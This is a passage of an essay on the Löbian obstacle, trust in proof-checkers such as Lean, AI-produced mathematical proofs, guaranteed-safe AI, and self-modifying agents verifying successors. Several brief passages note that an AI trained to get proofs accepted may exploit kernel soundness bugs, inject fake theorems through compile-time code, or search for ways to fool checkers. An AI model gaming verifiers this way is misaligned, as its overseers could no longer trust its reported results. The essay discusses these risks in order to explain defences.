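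Rogers replied that M needs only valid PA proofs from its assistant, whatever else the assistant believes. Both machines could hold beliefs about soundness, provided they accepted only PA proofs from each other. The assistant's extra axioms could even be inconsistent, as long as it never used them in a proof it reported. Rogers accepts Löb's theorem and the mathematics built on it, but rejects any definition of trust under which an agent fails to trust itself. The commenter later regretted insisting on one such definition, but still did not understand how Rogers's agent would work.

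This reply does solve M's original problem. M uses its belief about PA to get from □A to A, and the assistant doesn't need that belief because it only has to prove things. In the tower, M is at T(1) and the assistant is at T(0). The trouble returns if M wants the assistant to run the plant in its place and to have an assistant of its own. The assistant would then have to get from □A to A as M does, so it would be acting on conclusions drawn in T(1), and M cannot prove in T(1) that such conclusions are always true. For Rogers, whether a subordinate will act as it should is a separate problem. The commenter thought a solution had to cover that problem too, since the point of trusting another agent is to be able to leave the task to it.

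### Assertible instead of true

Weaver proposes that M affirm something weaker than the truth of its theorems, namely that they are assertible. A sentence is assertible, in Weaver's sense, if there is a perfect rational justification for it, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. Weaver adds a predicate for assertibility to M's language and gives it six axioms, which also apply to sentences that contain the predicate.

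- "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is.
- "A and B" is assertible exactly when both are.
- If A(n) is assertible for some number n, then "for some n, A(n)" is assertible.
- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when each A(n) is.
- If "if A, then B" is assertible and A is assertible, then B is assertible.
- If A, then A is assertible. Weaver calls this *capture*.

Capture would be false of provability in PA. Weaver justifies it for assertibility by reading the logic constructively. On this reading, having A means having a proof of A, and anyone who has a proof can recognise it as one. Because the logic is read constructively, M may not assume "A or not A" when A mentions assertibility.

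The list omits the converse of capture, *release*: if A is assertible, then A. Accepting release would mean accepting all proofs as valid at once, including those that use release, which Weaver regards as circular. It would also cause a contradiction. Let N be the sentence "N is not assertible". If N held, it would be assertible by capture and, by definition, not assertible. So N is false. By release, N would be true if it were assertible. Since N is false, it is not assertible. But this is N itself, which we just showed to be false. Without release, the argument stops at "N is false", and no contradiction follows.

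In exchange, M gets a proof about its own current system, which no level of the tower could give it. Weaver adds the jump axiom, which states that all the other axioms are assertible. The system can then reason about its own proofs.

1. All the axioms are assertible. The jump axiom covers the others, and capture covers the jump axiom itself.
2. Suppose that two lines of a proof, A and "if A, then B", are assertible. Then B, which follows by modus ponens, is assertible too.
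3. So every line of every proof is assertible, by induction along the proof.
4. So every theorem of this system is assertible.

The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible. It can prove, for each n, that "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable and therefore assertible, and the axiom for "for every n" combines the cases.

To use this, Weaver changes the licensing rule so that whenever A licenses an action, "A is assertible" licenses it too. The alert then lets M act, since whatever is provable is assertible. If M proves that every A(n) is provable, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible. And if M proves "A or □A", then A is assertible, by capture if A holds and by line 4 if □A holds.

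M still cannot infer A itself. Its builders have to decide that assertibility is enough to act on, and the case for that decision comes from outside M's logic. Weaver proves that if the original system is sound, M will never prove that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, or that it is assertible that such a sentence is assertible, and so on. But if M started from PA plus "PA is inconsistent", it would have a licence to act on any sentence, just as under the simpler repair.

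The axioms are also compatible with a reading on which every sentence is assertible, including 0 = 1. Weaver uses this reading to show that adding the axioms to a consistent system never makes it inconsistent. It follows that M cannot prove of any sentence that it is not assertible. M's proof that all its theorems are assertible is a much weaker endorsement than it sounds, because M has not ruled out that every sentence is assertible.

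*Proving Unprovability* (Whittle 2017) describes an even easier way for a system to affirm its own consistency. A PA proof of a sentence counts only if no proof of the same length or shorter proves its negation. PA can then prove that no two proofs that count contradict each other. But under the same definition, the system in Frege's *Grundgesetze*, which is inconsistent, can prove this about its own proofs too. Whittle still thinks the usual reading of Gödel's second theorem is too broad, because a theory can prove its own consistency if it expresses provability with a new predicate that does not satisfy all of D1, D2 and D3.

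Weaver's solution is for an assistant that only proves theorems. If the assistant may also act, M has to approve in advance every judgement it might make. For a line of such agents, Weaver requires each to show that "it is assertible that it is assertible that … its action achieves the goal", with one fewer "it is assertible that" for each successive agent. Ordinary numbers would run out, so Weaver counts the repetitions with symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, and adds axioms saying that κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on forever. Any finite set of these axioms can be satisfied, so the whole list is consistent, but no ordinary natural numbers satisfy all of them. The falling numbers in Fallenstein's chains guaranteed that the chains would reach a machine that had found a proof, and Weaver's symbols remove that guarantee.

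### Knowing without knowing that one knows

The remaining option is to change the rules for knowledge and belief, as Seth Ahrenbach does in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. Standard logics of knowledge have an axiom called Truth, under which whatever an agent knows is true. Many also have positive introspection, the counterpart of D3, under which an agent that knows A knows that it knows A. When an agent can also consider sentences about its own knowledge, Löb's theorem applies, and together with Truth it implies that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods.

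Ahrenbach keeps Truth and gives up positive introspection. He must also give up negative introspection, by which an agent that does not know A knows that it doesn't, because together with Truth it implies positive introspection. The agent's beliefs must be consistent, and it may believe A only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows A. Ahrenbach rejects as overconfident a stronger rule, under which the agent would believe that it knows everything it believes. An agent in this logic can know something without being able to tell that it does. Ahrenbach considers this realistic for people, and it probably is, but it is less attractive in a machine that is supposed to act only on what it knows.

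The builders could not apply this remedy to □ itself, because D3 is a fact about PA's proofs. They would have to give M a separate notion of knowledge. M could then reason that if the assistant knows A, A is true. This would not give M the trust it was missing, because the alert shows only that the assistant has proved A. To conclude that the assistant knows A, M would need to believe that what PA proves is true, which is the soundness of PA again.

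A more serious problem is that the proposed logic of knowledge is inconsistent even without positive introspection if it allows self-referential sentences, and Ahrenbach insists that a logic for humanlike agents must allow them. The argument about Gödel's sentence did not use D3, and it also works for knowledge. Take the sentence "M does not know this sentence". If M knew it, it would be true, by Truth, and M would not know it. So M does not know it, which makes the sentence true. But this reasoning proves the sentence, and M knows every theorem of its logic, so M does know it. Whittle gives the same argument for provability. Ahrenbach does describe a situation in which Löb's theorem fails for belief, where A is false and M believes exactly what is true. But the example works only because it leaves out self-referential sentences like the one used to prove the theorem, "if M believes this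 sentence, then A", which in that situation would be true exactly if it were false.

The rules for belief avoid the contradiction because they do not require M's beliefs to be true. If M also believed that each of its beliefs was true, the same argument would make its beliefs contradict each other. M would believe "M does not believe this sentence", believe that it believed that sentence, and believe that it did not. So under these rules, M's beliefs can be consistent only if M has no general confidence that they are true.

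## What does a proof-checker's verdict leave its user to judge?

M cannot establish from inside PA that PA proves only truths, so its builders have to believe this on M's behalf. People who use real proof-checkers likewise have to trust the logic, along with the rest of the trusted base, which is all the code, hardware and assumptions that must be right for a checker's verdict to be right.

In 2026 this became more than a specialist's worry, because AI systems began to produce important proofs faster than people could read them. Many of these proofs come with code for Lean, a programming language and proof-checker popular with mathematicians. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction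 of three papers, none of which had Lean code. The post advises that Lean code carries important evidence, but that AI-written code needs some further tests first. In many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

### One theorem, from claim to verdict

A small theorem can show what a verdict depends on. One example is the earlier fact that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is not prime because it has two large factors. To have Lean check this, a user writes the formal statement `¬ Nat.Prime 147573952589676412927`, where ¬ means "not". The user then adds a proof that supplies the two factors and cites a library theorem that a product of two numbers other than 1 is never prime, and Lean accepts the file.

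The statement has to be about the right number. If the user had dropped a digit, an automatic prover might well still have proved that the resulting number is not prime, since most large numbers aren't.

`Nat.Prime` also has to mean "prime". Lean uses only the definition behind the name. Suppose somebody had defined a prime as a number divisible only by itself. Since 1 divides everything, no number above 1 would be prime by this definition, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that 7 is not prime.

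The user must also judge the axioms. Lean's logic is a type theory, much stronger than PA, and proofs in it usually draw on three further axioms. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem. The list is worth checking because users can add any axiom, including a false one, and because it includes `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, if the theorem depends on it. Sometimes the axioms are the most debatable part. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas 2026) codifies in Lean an argument from theoretical physics for which no rigorous proof is within reach. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the stated axioms, but physicists still have to decide whether to accept them.

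The part of Lean that checks proofs is a C++ program. It calls a separate library for arithmetic with large numbers, because working out the product by counting up from 0 would take more than a hundred quintillion steps. A bug in that library could let a false product through. A compiler also has to translate the C++ into machine code without changing what it does. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture by Ken Thompson published in 1984, showed how a compiler could insert a back door into the programs it compiles, and into new copies of itself, while all the source code looked clean. The processor then has to carry out the machine code correctly. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong.

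The list matters when a proof runs to a million lines, but hardly at all for this theorem, since anyone can do the multiplication on paper. Other programs can check some of the items, but the regress argument applies to those programs too, so at some point a person has to rely on something without checking it further.

### A kernel small enough to read

A practical proof-checker is a large program that searches for missing steps, manages libraries and displays results, and nobody could rule out mistakes in all that code. In the 1970s Robin Milner and colleagues designed LCF to deal with this problem. LCF had a data type for theorems, and only a few short functions, corresponding to the axioms and rules of inference, could create data of that type. All the other code had to use these functions, now known as the kernel, to create a theorem. A mistake elsewhere might waste the user's time, but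 it could not produce a false theorem, just as a careless assistant could not harm M while M still checked every proof.

HOL Light, a later system built this way, has a kernel of about 400 lines, which a programmer can read in a day or two. In another design, the large program writes the whole proof to a file and a small, separate program checks it. Readers then don't need to trust the large program, and they can write the small one themselves.

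Pollack (1998), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, separates the question of whether a text is a proof of some formal statement from the question of what that statement means. A machine can settle the first question, and a reader who distrusts one checker can use a simpler one. But no machine can settle whether the statement means what the reader has in mind, because what the reader has in mind is not a formal object. Somebody has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, though not the proof, which is normally far longer.

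Even reading the statement requires some trust in the program that displays it. Freek Wiedijk's *Pollack-Inconsistency* (2012) shows that several well-known systems could print a formula and then fail to read it back as the same formula. If a system lets a user name a variable "1 + 1", for example, it could display a valid theorem about that variable that looks like a false statement about numbers. The kernel would have made no mistake, but the user would believe something false.

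### Proving that a checker is correct

Because kernels are short, people have tried to prove them correct. If "correct" includes never proving a falsehood, a consistent checker's own logic can't supply the whole proof, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Every project has therefore left something out or assumed something more, just as M had to climb the tower of theories to endorse the level below.

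Harrison (2006), in *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light to examine a model of its own kernel. Without any extra assumption, HOL Light could prove its logic sound with the axiom of infinity, which provides an infinite collection, removed. To prove the full logic sound, Harrison added an axiom that provides a still larger universe. The model left out the kernel's rules for introducing definitions and the behaviour of the programming language the kernel is written in.

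Later projects took verification closer to the machine. *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (Myreen and Davis, 2014) reports the verification of Milawa, a prover with a 1,700-line kernel. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022) describes a clone of HOL Light. Both teams did their proofs in another checker, HOL4. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2025) reports on MetaRocq, a project to verify the kernel of Rocq, a checker formerly called Coq. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second checker for Lean's proofs, written in Lean so that Lean can be used to reason about it.

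| Project | What it established | What it had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light (Harrison) | A model of the kernel, without definitions, proves only truths | An axiom for a larger universe, unless HOL Light gives up its axiom of infinity |
| Milawa | The prover never accepts a falsehood, down to the machine code that runs it | The stronger logic of HOL4 |
| Candle | Every theorem the machine code exports is valid in the logic | A universe of sets that HOL4 cannot prove to exist |
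| MetaRocq | A checker for most of Rocq's core language accepts exactly what that language's rules allow | Every computation the language permits comes to an end, which implies consistency |
| Lean4Lean | In 2024, a complete second checker and the first steps of a proof that it is correct | For the consistency of Lean's logic, infinities too large for ordinary set theory to prove that they exist |

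The assumptions in the right-hand column are probably safe, since most mathematicians who accept these logics would accept them too. Errors are more likely to come from the code, and the verified checkers remove much of that risk.

HOL4 checked the proof that Candle is correct, and nobody has verified HOL4 to the same depth. This gap could lead Candle to accept a falsehood only if HOL4 had a bug that happened to let through a false claim about Candle. A random bug is unlikely to do that, so verifying Candle does more than move the risk to HOL4. But a system searching for ways to fool both checkers might manage it, so the verification gives less assurance when the proofs come from a source that might be doing this.

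Milawa also implements an idea that M's builders considered. Its kernel accepts only very small steps, which makes long proofs impractical. So a user can write a faster checker and prove to the kernel that whatever the faster checker accepts has a proof of the original kind. The new checker then takes over, and the user can repeat the process with an even faster one. No checker in the sequence proves anything that the original kernel could not. Milawa thus accepts a proof that a proof exists in place of the proof itself, which is the same repair that let M act on □A. Like M, Milawa does not prove that its own logic is sound, and the proof of that came from HOL4.

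### Bugs in real checkers

Sozeau and colleagues note that people have found about one critical bug a year in Coq. One bug let anyone prove a contradiction because a fast evaluator mishandled data types with more than 255 constructors, the basic forms that data of a type can take. In Isabelle, another widely used checker, the features for defining types and constants were safe separately, but a user could combine them into a circular definition and derive a contradiction, until Kunčar and Popescu's *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2015) worked out which combinations are safe. Lean's kernel had a soundness bug too. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, wrote a postmortem on it dated 1 August 2026, which Xena cites as a reason some people now discount Lean verdicts altogether.

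Someone can prove a contradiction by exploiting a bug in a proof-checker's kernel, but most proofs don't rely on the bug, so finding one is not a reason to distrust the whole library. Once the developers have fixed the bug, they can recheck the library with the corrected kernel and see whether any proofs fail.

A person formalising a theorem in good faith is very unlikely to hit a soundness bug without noticing, but an AI system trained to get files accepted has an incentive to find one. Lean also runs programs while it compiles a file, and a hostile program could write a "theorem" into Lean's records without passing it to the kernel. Rechecking the raw proof in a separate process catches this.

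*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay about an OpenAI proof discussed below, lists the main checks for an outsider: compiling the code in a clean environment, going through its imports and axioms, and confirming that the formal statements match the original problem. The essay reports finding no announcement by 20 September, twelve days after the proof came out, that anyone outside the company had done these checks.

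An independent checker such as Lean4Lean adds the most assurance when it shares little code with the original, for the same reason that M's two checkers needed independent errors. According to Carneiro, Lean4Lean ran only 20 to 50 per cent slower than Lean's kernel and could check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, so a second check takes little computing time.

When a proof is written in ordinary language, whether an error is found can depend on the reviewer. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript that GPT-6 Pro drafted and another OpenAI tool, Codex, reviewed. A separate AI reviewing system, OSVerify, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error, which invalidated the proof again. OSVerify has run on an OpenAI model in another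 case, so its procedure may have helped more than a difference in model.

### When the specification is wrong

Suppose the builders of M's chemical plant want the pressures in tanks 1 and 2 never to differ by more than 10 units. Somebody writes this as "p − q is at most 10", where p and q are the two pressures, given as natural numbers. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 20 is 0. A controller that let the pressures drift to 3 and 20 would satisfy the specification, and Lean would accept a proof that the controller is correct, with every step of the proof valid.

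Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) measured how much such gaps matter in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They took three systems in which several computers cooperate over a network, and whose developers had proved them correct. They read the code around the proofs and tested the systems with faults and awkward inputs. They found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the layer that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system
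- 3 in the specifications
- 2 in the verification tools

One system assumed that the network would never deliver the same message twice, but real networks sometimes do. One specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. Yet the team found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered, which are notoriously hard to get right. The proofs worked as intended, and the bugs were concentrated in the parts that people had assumed were correct. The team's tool for testing those parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

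The study is nearly ten years old, and AI systems now write many specifications as well as proofs. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reported that language models perfectly translated about a quarter of the competition problems tried into formal statements. By 2025 the reported figure for miniF2F, a popular set of competition problems, was 97 per cent. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) tested translation and proof together, and counted a solution only when the formal proof matched the original question. The best combination of systems solved about 36 per cent of the problems, whereas one might expect about two thirds from the separate rates of 97 per cent for translation and 69 per cent for proof. Much of the shortfall came from the benchmark, because the formal version of more than half of the problems did not agree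 with the version in words. After the team corrected these problems, the best result rose to 70 per cent.

Today's models would do much better, but careful people still get formal statements wrong. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public project that writes the prize problems as formal statements and logs its corrections. In April 2026 the maintainers closed a loophole in the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the motion of fluids. The loophole involved a vacuous domain, and a claim about everything in an empty domain is trivially true. In June they removed a version that joined the problem's alternatives with "or". It came back in July, and they removed it again in September. An independent review that month also found that a condition in the Yang–Mills problem was reversed. These are short statements of some of the best-known problems in mathematics, and they can be compared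 with an official description. A specification for a power grid would be longer and less familiar, with no such description to check it against.

### What was left for the Yang–Mills committee

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. A Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that the quantum version exists as a mathematical object in four dimensions and that it has a property called the mass gap. In October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model proved existence for pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter such as quarks. The company gave the proof to a committee of five outside physicists, chaired by David Gross.

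Lean had already accepted the formal proof, which runs to about a million lines, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The committee members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, but they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

They could do so because they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) described these checks in their second statement, on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. Their fourth statement, on 25 November, reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first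 "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them.

A valid existence theorem can be too weak, because it shows only that at least one object meets a list of conditions. If the list is too short, the object may not be what people were looking for. Lean will not detect this, since it checks the object only against the list. Adding conditions narrows the possibilities, but only someone who already knows what Yang–Mills theory is can tell when the list is long enough.

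Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist, thinks the committee accepted too little. In his blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official description of the prize problem, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless the proof also establishes further properties of the result. Roughly, a compactness argument shows that a series of approximations has some limit but shows little about that limit. Woit believes OpenAI proved this kind of existence, and that describing it as part of the prize problem is misleading. In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he adds that the committee's assessments mostly consist of checking that the Lean code agrees with the claims in ordinary language.

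None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Woit and the committee disagree about what it achieves. To resolve that, they would have to compare the theorem's conditions with the official text and with what physicists want from a quantum theory, and running Lean again would not help. The committee also judged that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on, and Lean does not check attribution.

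### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to use proof to make powerful AI systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world outside it. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that people can audit, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm rather than an assurance that none will occur.

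For M's plant, the world model would cover the valves, the pipes and the chemistry, and the specification might be that the pressure never reaches bursting point. Nearly all the plan's difficulty lies in the world model and the specification. Suppose the world model includes the assumption that a valve closes within 0.2 seconds of a command. If corrosion slows the valve to half a second, the certificate will still be valid, but the plant may explode.

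Andrew Dickson made this sort of objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs apply to symbols, and they apply to the world only as far as the symbols describe it well. The threats that worry people most, such as an AI system helping somebody design a pathogen, involve cells, bodies and societies that nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a good model, people would need to measure the starting conditions accurately and make sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment. Dickson also expected advances in AI to come too late to help much with formal verification.

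The last point looks weaker now than it did in 2024, at least for finding proofs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that each program met its specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and on 27 per cent of those in Lean. A year later an AI system produced the million lines of the Yang–Mills proof. But each task in the benchmark began with a complete specification. Finding proofs more easily makes the verifier easier to build, but not the other two components.

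Defenders of the programme can reply that a world model can be deliberately pessimistic instead of complete, for example by allowing for valves that take anything up to two seconds to close. A controller that is safe across that range will be safe in the real plant if the real valve falls within it. Engineers have long used safety margins this way, and the method works well for a plant because people know roughly what can go wrong. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded a £59 million programme on similar lines, Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The approach also suits software, where a specification can describe everything that matters, for instance by stating that a program never reads memory outside its own area. Dickson's objection still applies to an AI system that talks to millions of people, because nobody knows how to write a pessimistic model of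 everything a conversation might lead to.

### Believing a theorem without understanding its proof

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that machine verdicts could not replace what people do with proofs. They said that a written proof alone does not convince mathematicians of a theorem. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work, which exposes errors. De Millo and his co-authors thought a proof that a program is correct would get none of this attention, because such proofs are long, shallow and dull. They also expected the specification of a real program to be about as long and complicated as the program.

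The obvious reply to "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" is that a checker does not get bored, so once a small kernel has checked every step, people don't need to read them. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the paper a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. But its point about social processes has held up better than its prediction about verification. Thousands of people use the definitions in mathlib, and a bad one soon causes trouble for somebody. The Yang–Mills committee was a social process too. People now work together to scrutinise definitions, statements and kernels, which are much shorter than the proofs.

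Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, objected that nobody could survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof, meaning go through it and see that it works. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. Simon publishes ordinary proofs at first, but later his proofs become too long for anyone else to survey, and the Martians start to accept results because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. People have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but those grounds are empirical, so accepting the four-colour theorem meant changing what counts as a proof.

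Burge's answer was that mathematicians need no empirical premise about the computer. Paul Teller had given a different answer in *Computer Proof* (1980). He argued that people survey a proof to find out whether they have one, and that being surveyable isn't part of what a proof is. A computer gives them another way to find out. For the four-colour theorem, that way improved considerably in 2005, when Georges Gonthier completed a proof in Coq. Anyone who doubted Appel and Haken's special programs could then rely instead on a general-purpose kernel that many others had tested.

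A Lean verdict does not establish that the accompanying written proof is correct, though Teller's distinction, while useful, can suggest that it does. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, and supplied both written and Lean versions. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they do not match.

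They begin with a much simpler case, the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave OpenAI's GPT-6 a "proof" of this and asked for a translation into Lean. The "proof" wrongly factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. GPT-6 returned a Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true, but the user's argument for it is still wrong.

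The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof are more technical. One step divides by a differential operator, and the bound claimed in the written proof controls m derivatives of the result in terms of m + 4 derivatives of the input.

1. Break the input into waves, each with a frequency k made up of two whole numbers.
2. Dividing by the operator can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives by a further factor of about |k| to the power m.
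3. A bound on m + 4 derivatives of the input makes the waves shrink like 1/(1 + |k|) to the power m + 4.
4. What remains shrinks like 1/(1 + |k|)³, and in two dimensions the sum of all these terms is finite.

The corresponding Lean code assumes a bound on m + 5 derivatives and sums a series with a fourth power. This gives a weaker result, so the code does not establish the bound in the paper. Elsewhere, Bastounis and colleagues found that a bound on the effects of pressure takes a different form in Lean and rests on a different argument. They conclude that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct and that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

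Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general method can guarantee faithful translation. Resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in the worst case, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which is already impossible for a computer. Someone translating a particular paper may still succeed, but no checker can always determine whether a translation is faithful.

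Mistakes in the written versions seem to be common. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify examined eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision, so a reader who believed the theorems would have been right, but one who tried to learn the methods from the papers would have learned some errors.

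How much this matters depends on what someone wants from a proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay by a mathematician, mentions that an OpenAI model found the first group that is not "sofic", in a field the writer calls "above my pay grade". The writer takes the result to be accepted because Claude, Anthropic's model, later translated the whole proof into Lean. Deferring in this way is sensible for someone who just wants to know whether such groups exist, but an expert may want more. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, by Yuen, discusses an OpenAI proof that continues the work of one of Yuen's own papers. Yuen writes that checking all the calculations might take an afternoon, but would not show why anyone would have thought of the approach or what else it could prove.

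Twenty-five Fields Medalists criticize the direction of the whole field in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that Tao (2026) published. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object to treating the solutions as the goal. Solving a famous problem used to be a good test of progress because it required new insight, which others would then discuss and simplify until students could learn it from a textbook. If AI companies mass-produce verdicts of "true" and "false", they may do so without producing that insight.

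The medallists describe a process much like the one in De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, but their worry is different. In 1979 the critics thought that without such a process nobody would have good reason to believe a result. The medallists readily believe the results but fear losing the understanding that used to come with them.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to learn to interpret AI systems' output in the same way. The comparison is only partly fair, because people wrote the classification, and each part of it had at least one person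 who understood it when it appeared. Nobody understood the 1,147 pages on Yang–Mills theory in that way. The committee that accepted the theorem now plans to recruit experts and hold meetings so that physicists can work out how the proof goes.

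## Can a self-modifying system rely on a successor it has verified?

People who use a proof-checker can stop after it checks a proof and ask whether the theorem is the one they wanted. A self-modifying system skips this step unless its builders add it. Once its checker accepts a proof that a new version would do better, the system installs that version, which may include a new checker.

Suppose M now runs the chemical plant and plans to hand the job to a better version of itself. When M relied on its assistant, it had to justify one action from one reported proof. To rely on a successor, M has to approve in advance every action the successor might take, and the successor will base those actions on proofs that nobody has found yet.

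### A clever suggester and a plain verifier

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study this problem using an agent with three parts.

- The *fallback policy* gives a default action for every observation the agent might make.
- The *suggester* looks for something better. It returns an action and a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as that of the fallback action.
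- The *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the fallback action.

Nobody has to trust the suggester. At the plant, it might propose cutting the flow into tank 1 by 5 per cent, and the fallback might be to leave every setting alone. If the suggester sends a bad proof, the settings stay as they are. The agent also never has to calculate an expected utility, because the proof only needs a precise definition of it.

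If the formal system proves only truths, this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, as measured by the utility function its builders wrote down. The fallback can therefore be a policy that achieves little. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing", which is unlikely to destroy the world, and rely on the suggester to make the agent useful.

In this model, an action includes the state the agent leaves itself in, so rewriting its own code and leaving it unchanged are both actions like any other.

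### Approving a successor of the same design

Suppose the suggester proposes installing N, a new version with a better suggester and a new fallback policy. N will also act only on proofs that its own verifier has accepted. The old suggester has to prove that installing N is at least as good as taking the old fallback action. Fallenstein and Soares's argument, without a term for the chance that N breaks down, is as follows.

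1. The value of installing N is the average value of the actions N will take, weighted by how likely each observation is.
2. If N always followed its new fallback policy, this average would be at least the value of the old fallback action.
3. After any observation, N either takes its new fallback action or takes an action that its formal system proves to be at least as good.
4. Whatever N's formal system proves about such comparisons is true. *(This line needs N's logic to be sound.)*
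5. So after any observation, N's action is at least as good as its new fallback action.
6. So installing N is at least as good as the old fallback action.

Lines 1 and 2 are assumptions about the plant and the new fallback policy. Line 3 comes from reading N's code.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the old fallback action is worth 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. N is equally likely to find the pressure normal or high, and its new fallback is worth 0.80 if the pressure is normal and 0.60 if it is high. Those values average 0.70, so line 2 holds. By line 5, the action N actually takes is worth at least 0.80 if the pressure is normal and at least 0.60 if it is high, so installing N is worth at least 0.70, whatever N's suggester proposes.

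The argument doesn't depend on predicting what N will do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the general rule that one should talk about a successor's actions "only inside of quantifiers", meaning in claims like "after any observation, N's action is at least as good". The same page gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People couldn't foresee its moves, but they could believe it was trying to win because they knew how it searched for moves.

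### Two ways to fail

Suppose the agent and N both use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The suggester can prove lines 1 to 3 if it has a good enough description of the plant, but Löb's theorem keeps it from proving line 4. It therefore has no complete proof to send, and the agent takes its default action. This is the Löbian obstacle for successors, and it prevents the agent from approving N by this argument even if N differs from the current version only in having a faster suggester.

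The builders can't fix this by making line 4 an axiom. The agent and N would then share a system S, which is ZFC plus the soundness schema for S itself, and S is inconsistent for the same reason as PA*.

Since S contains line 4, by Löb's theorem S also proves that every possible action is at least as good as N's fallback action, after every observation. N's verifier would then accept any suggestion that came with this proof, including a suggestion to open both of the plant's valves.

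### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares also describe a failure that depends much less on the details of formal logic. An agent's goal is that it or a later version of it presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice again. Its fallback is to press, which has value 1. Waiting has value 1 if a later version presses the button, and 0 if none ever does.

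An agent that trusts its own logic can reason like this.

1. Suppose the agent waits now. At the next step it will either press the button or wait again.
2. If it presses, it achieves the goal.
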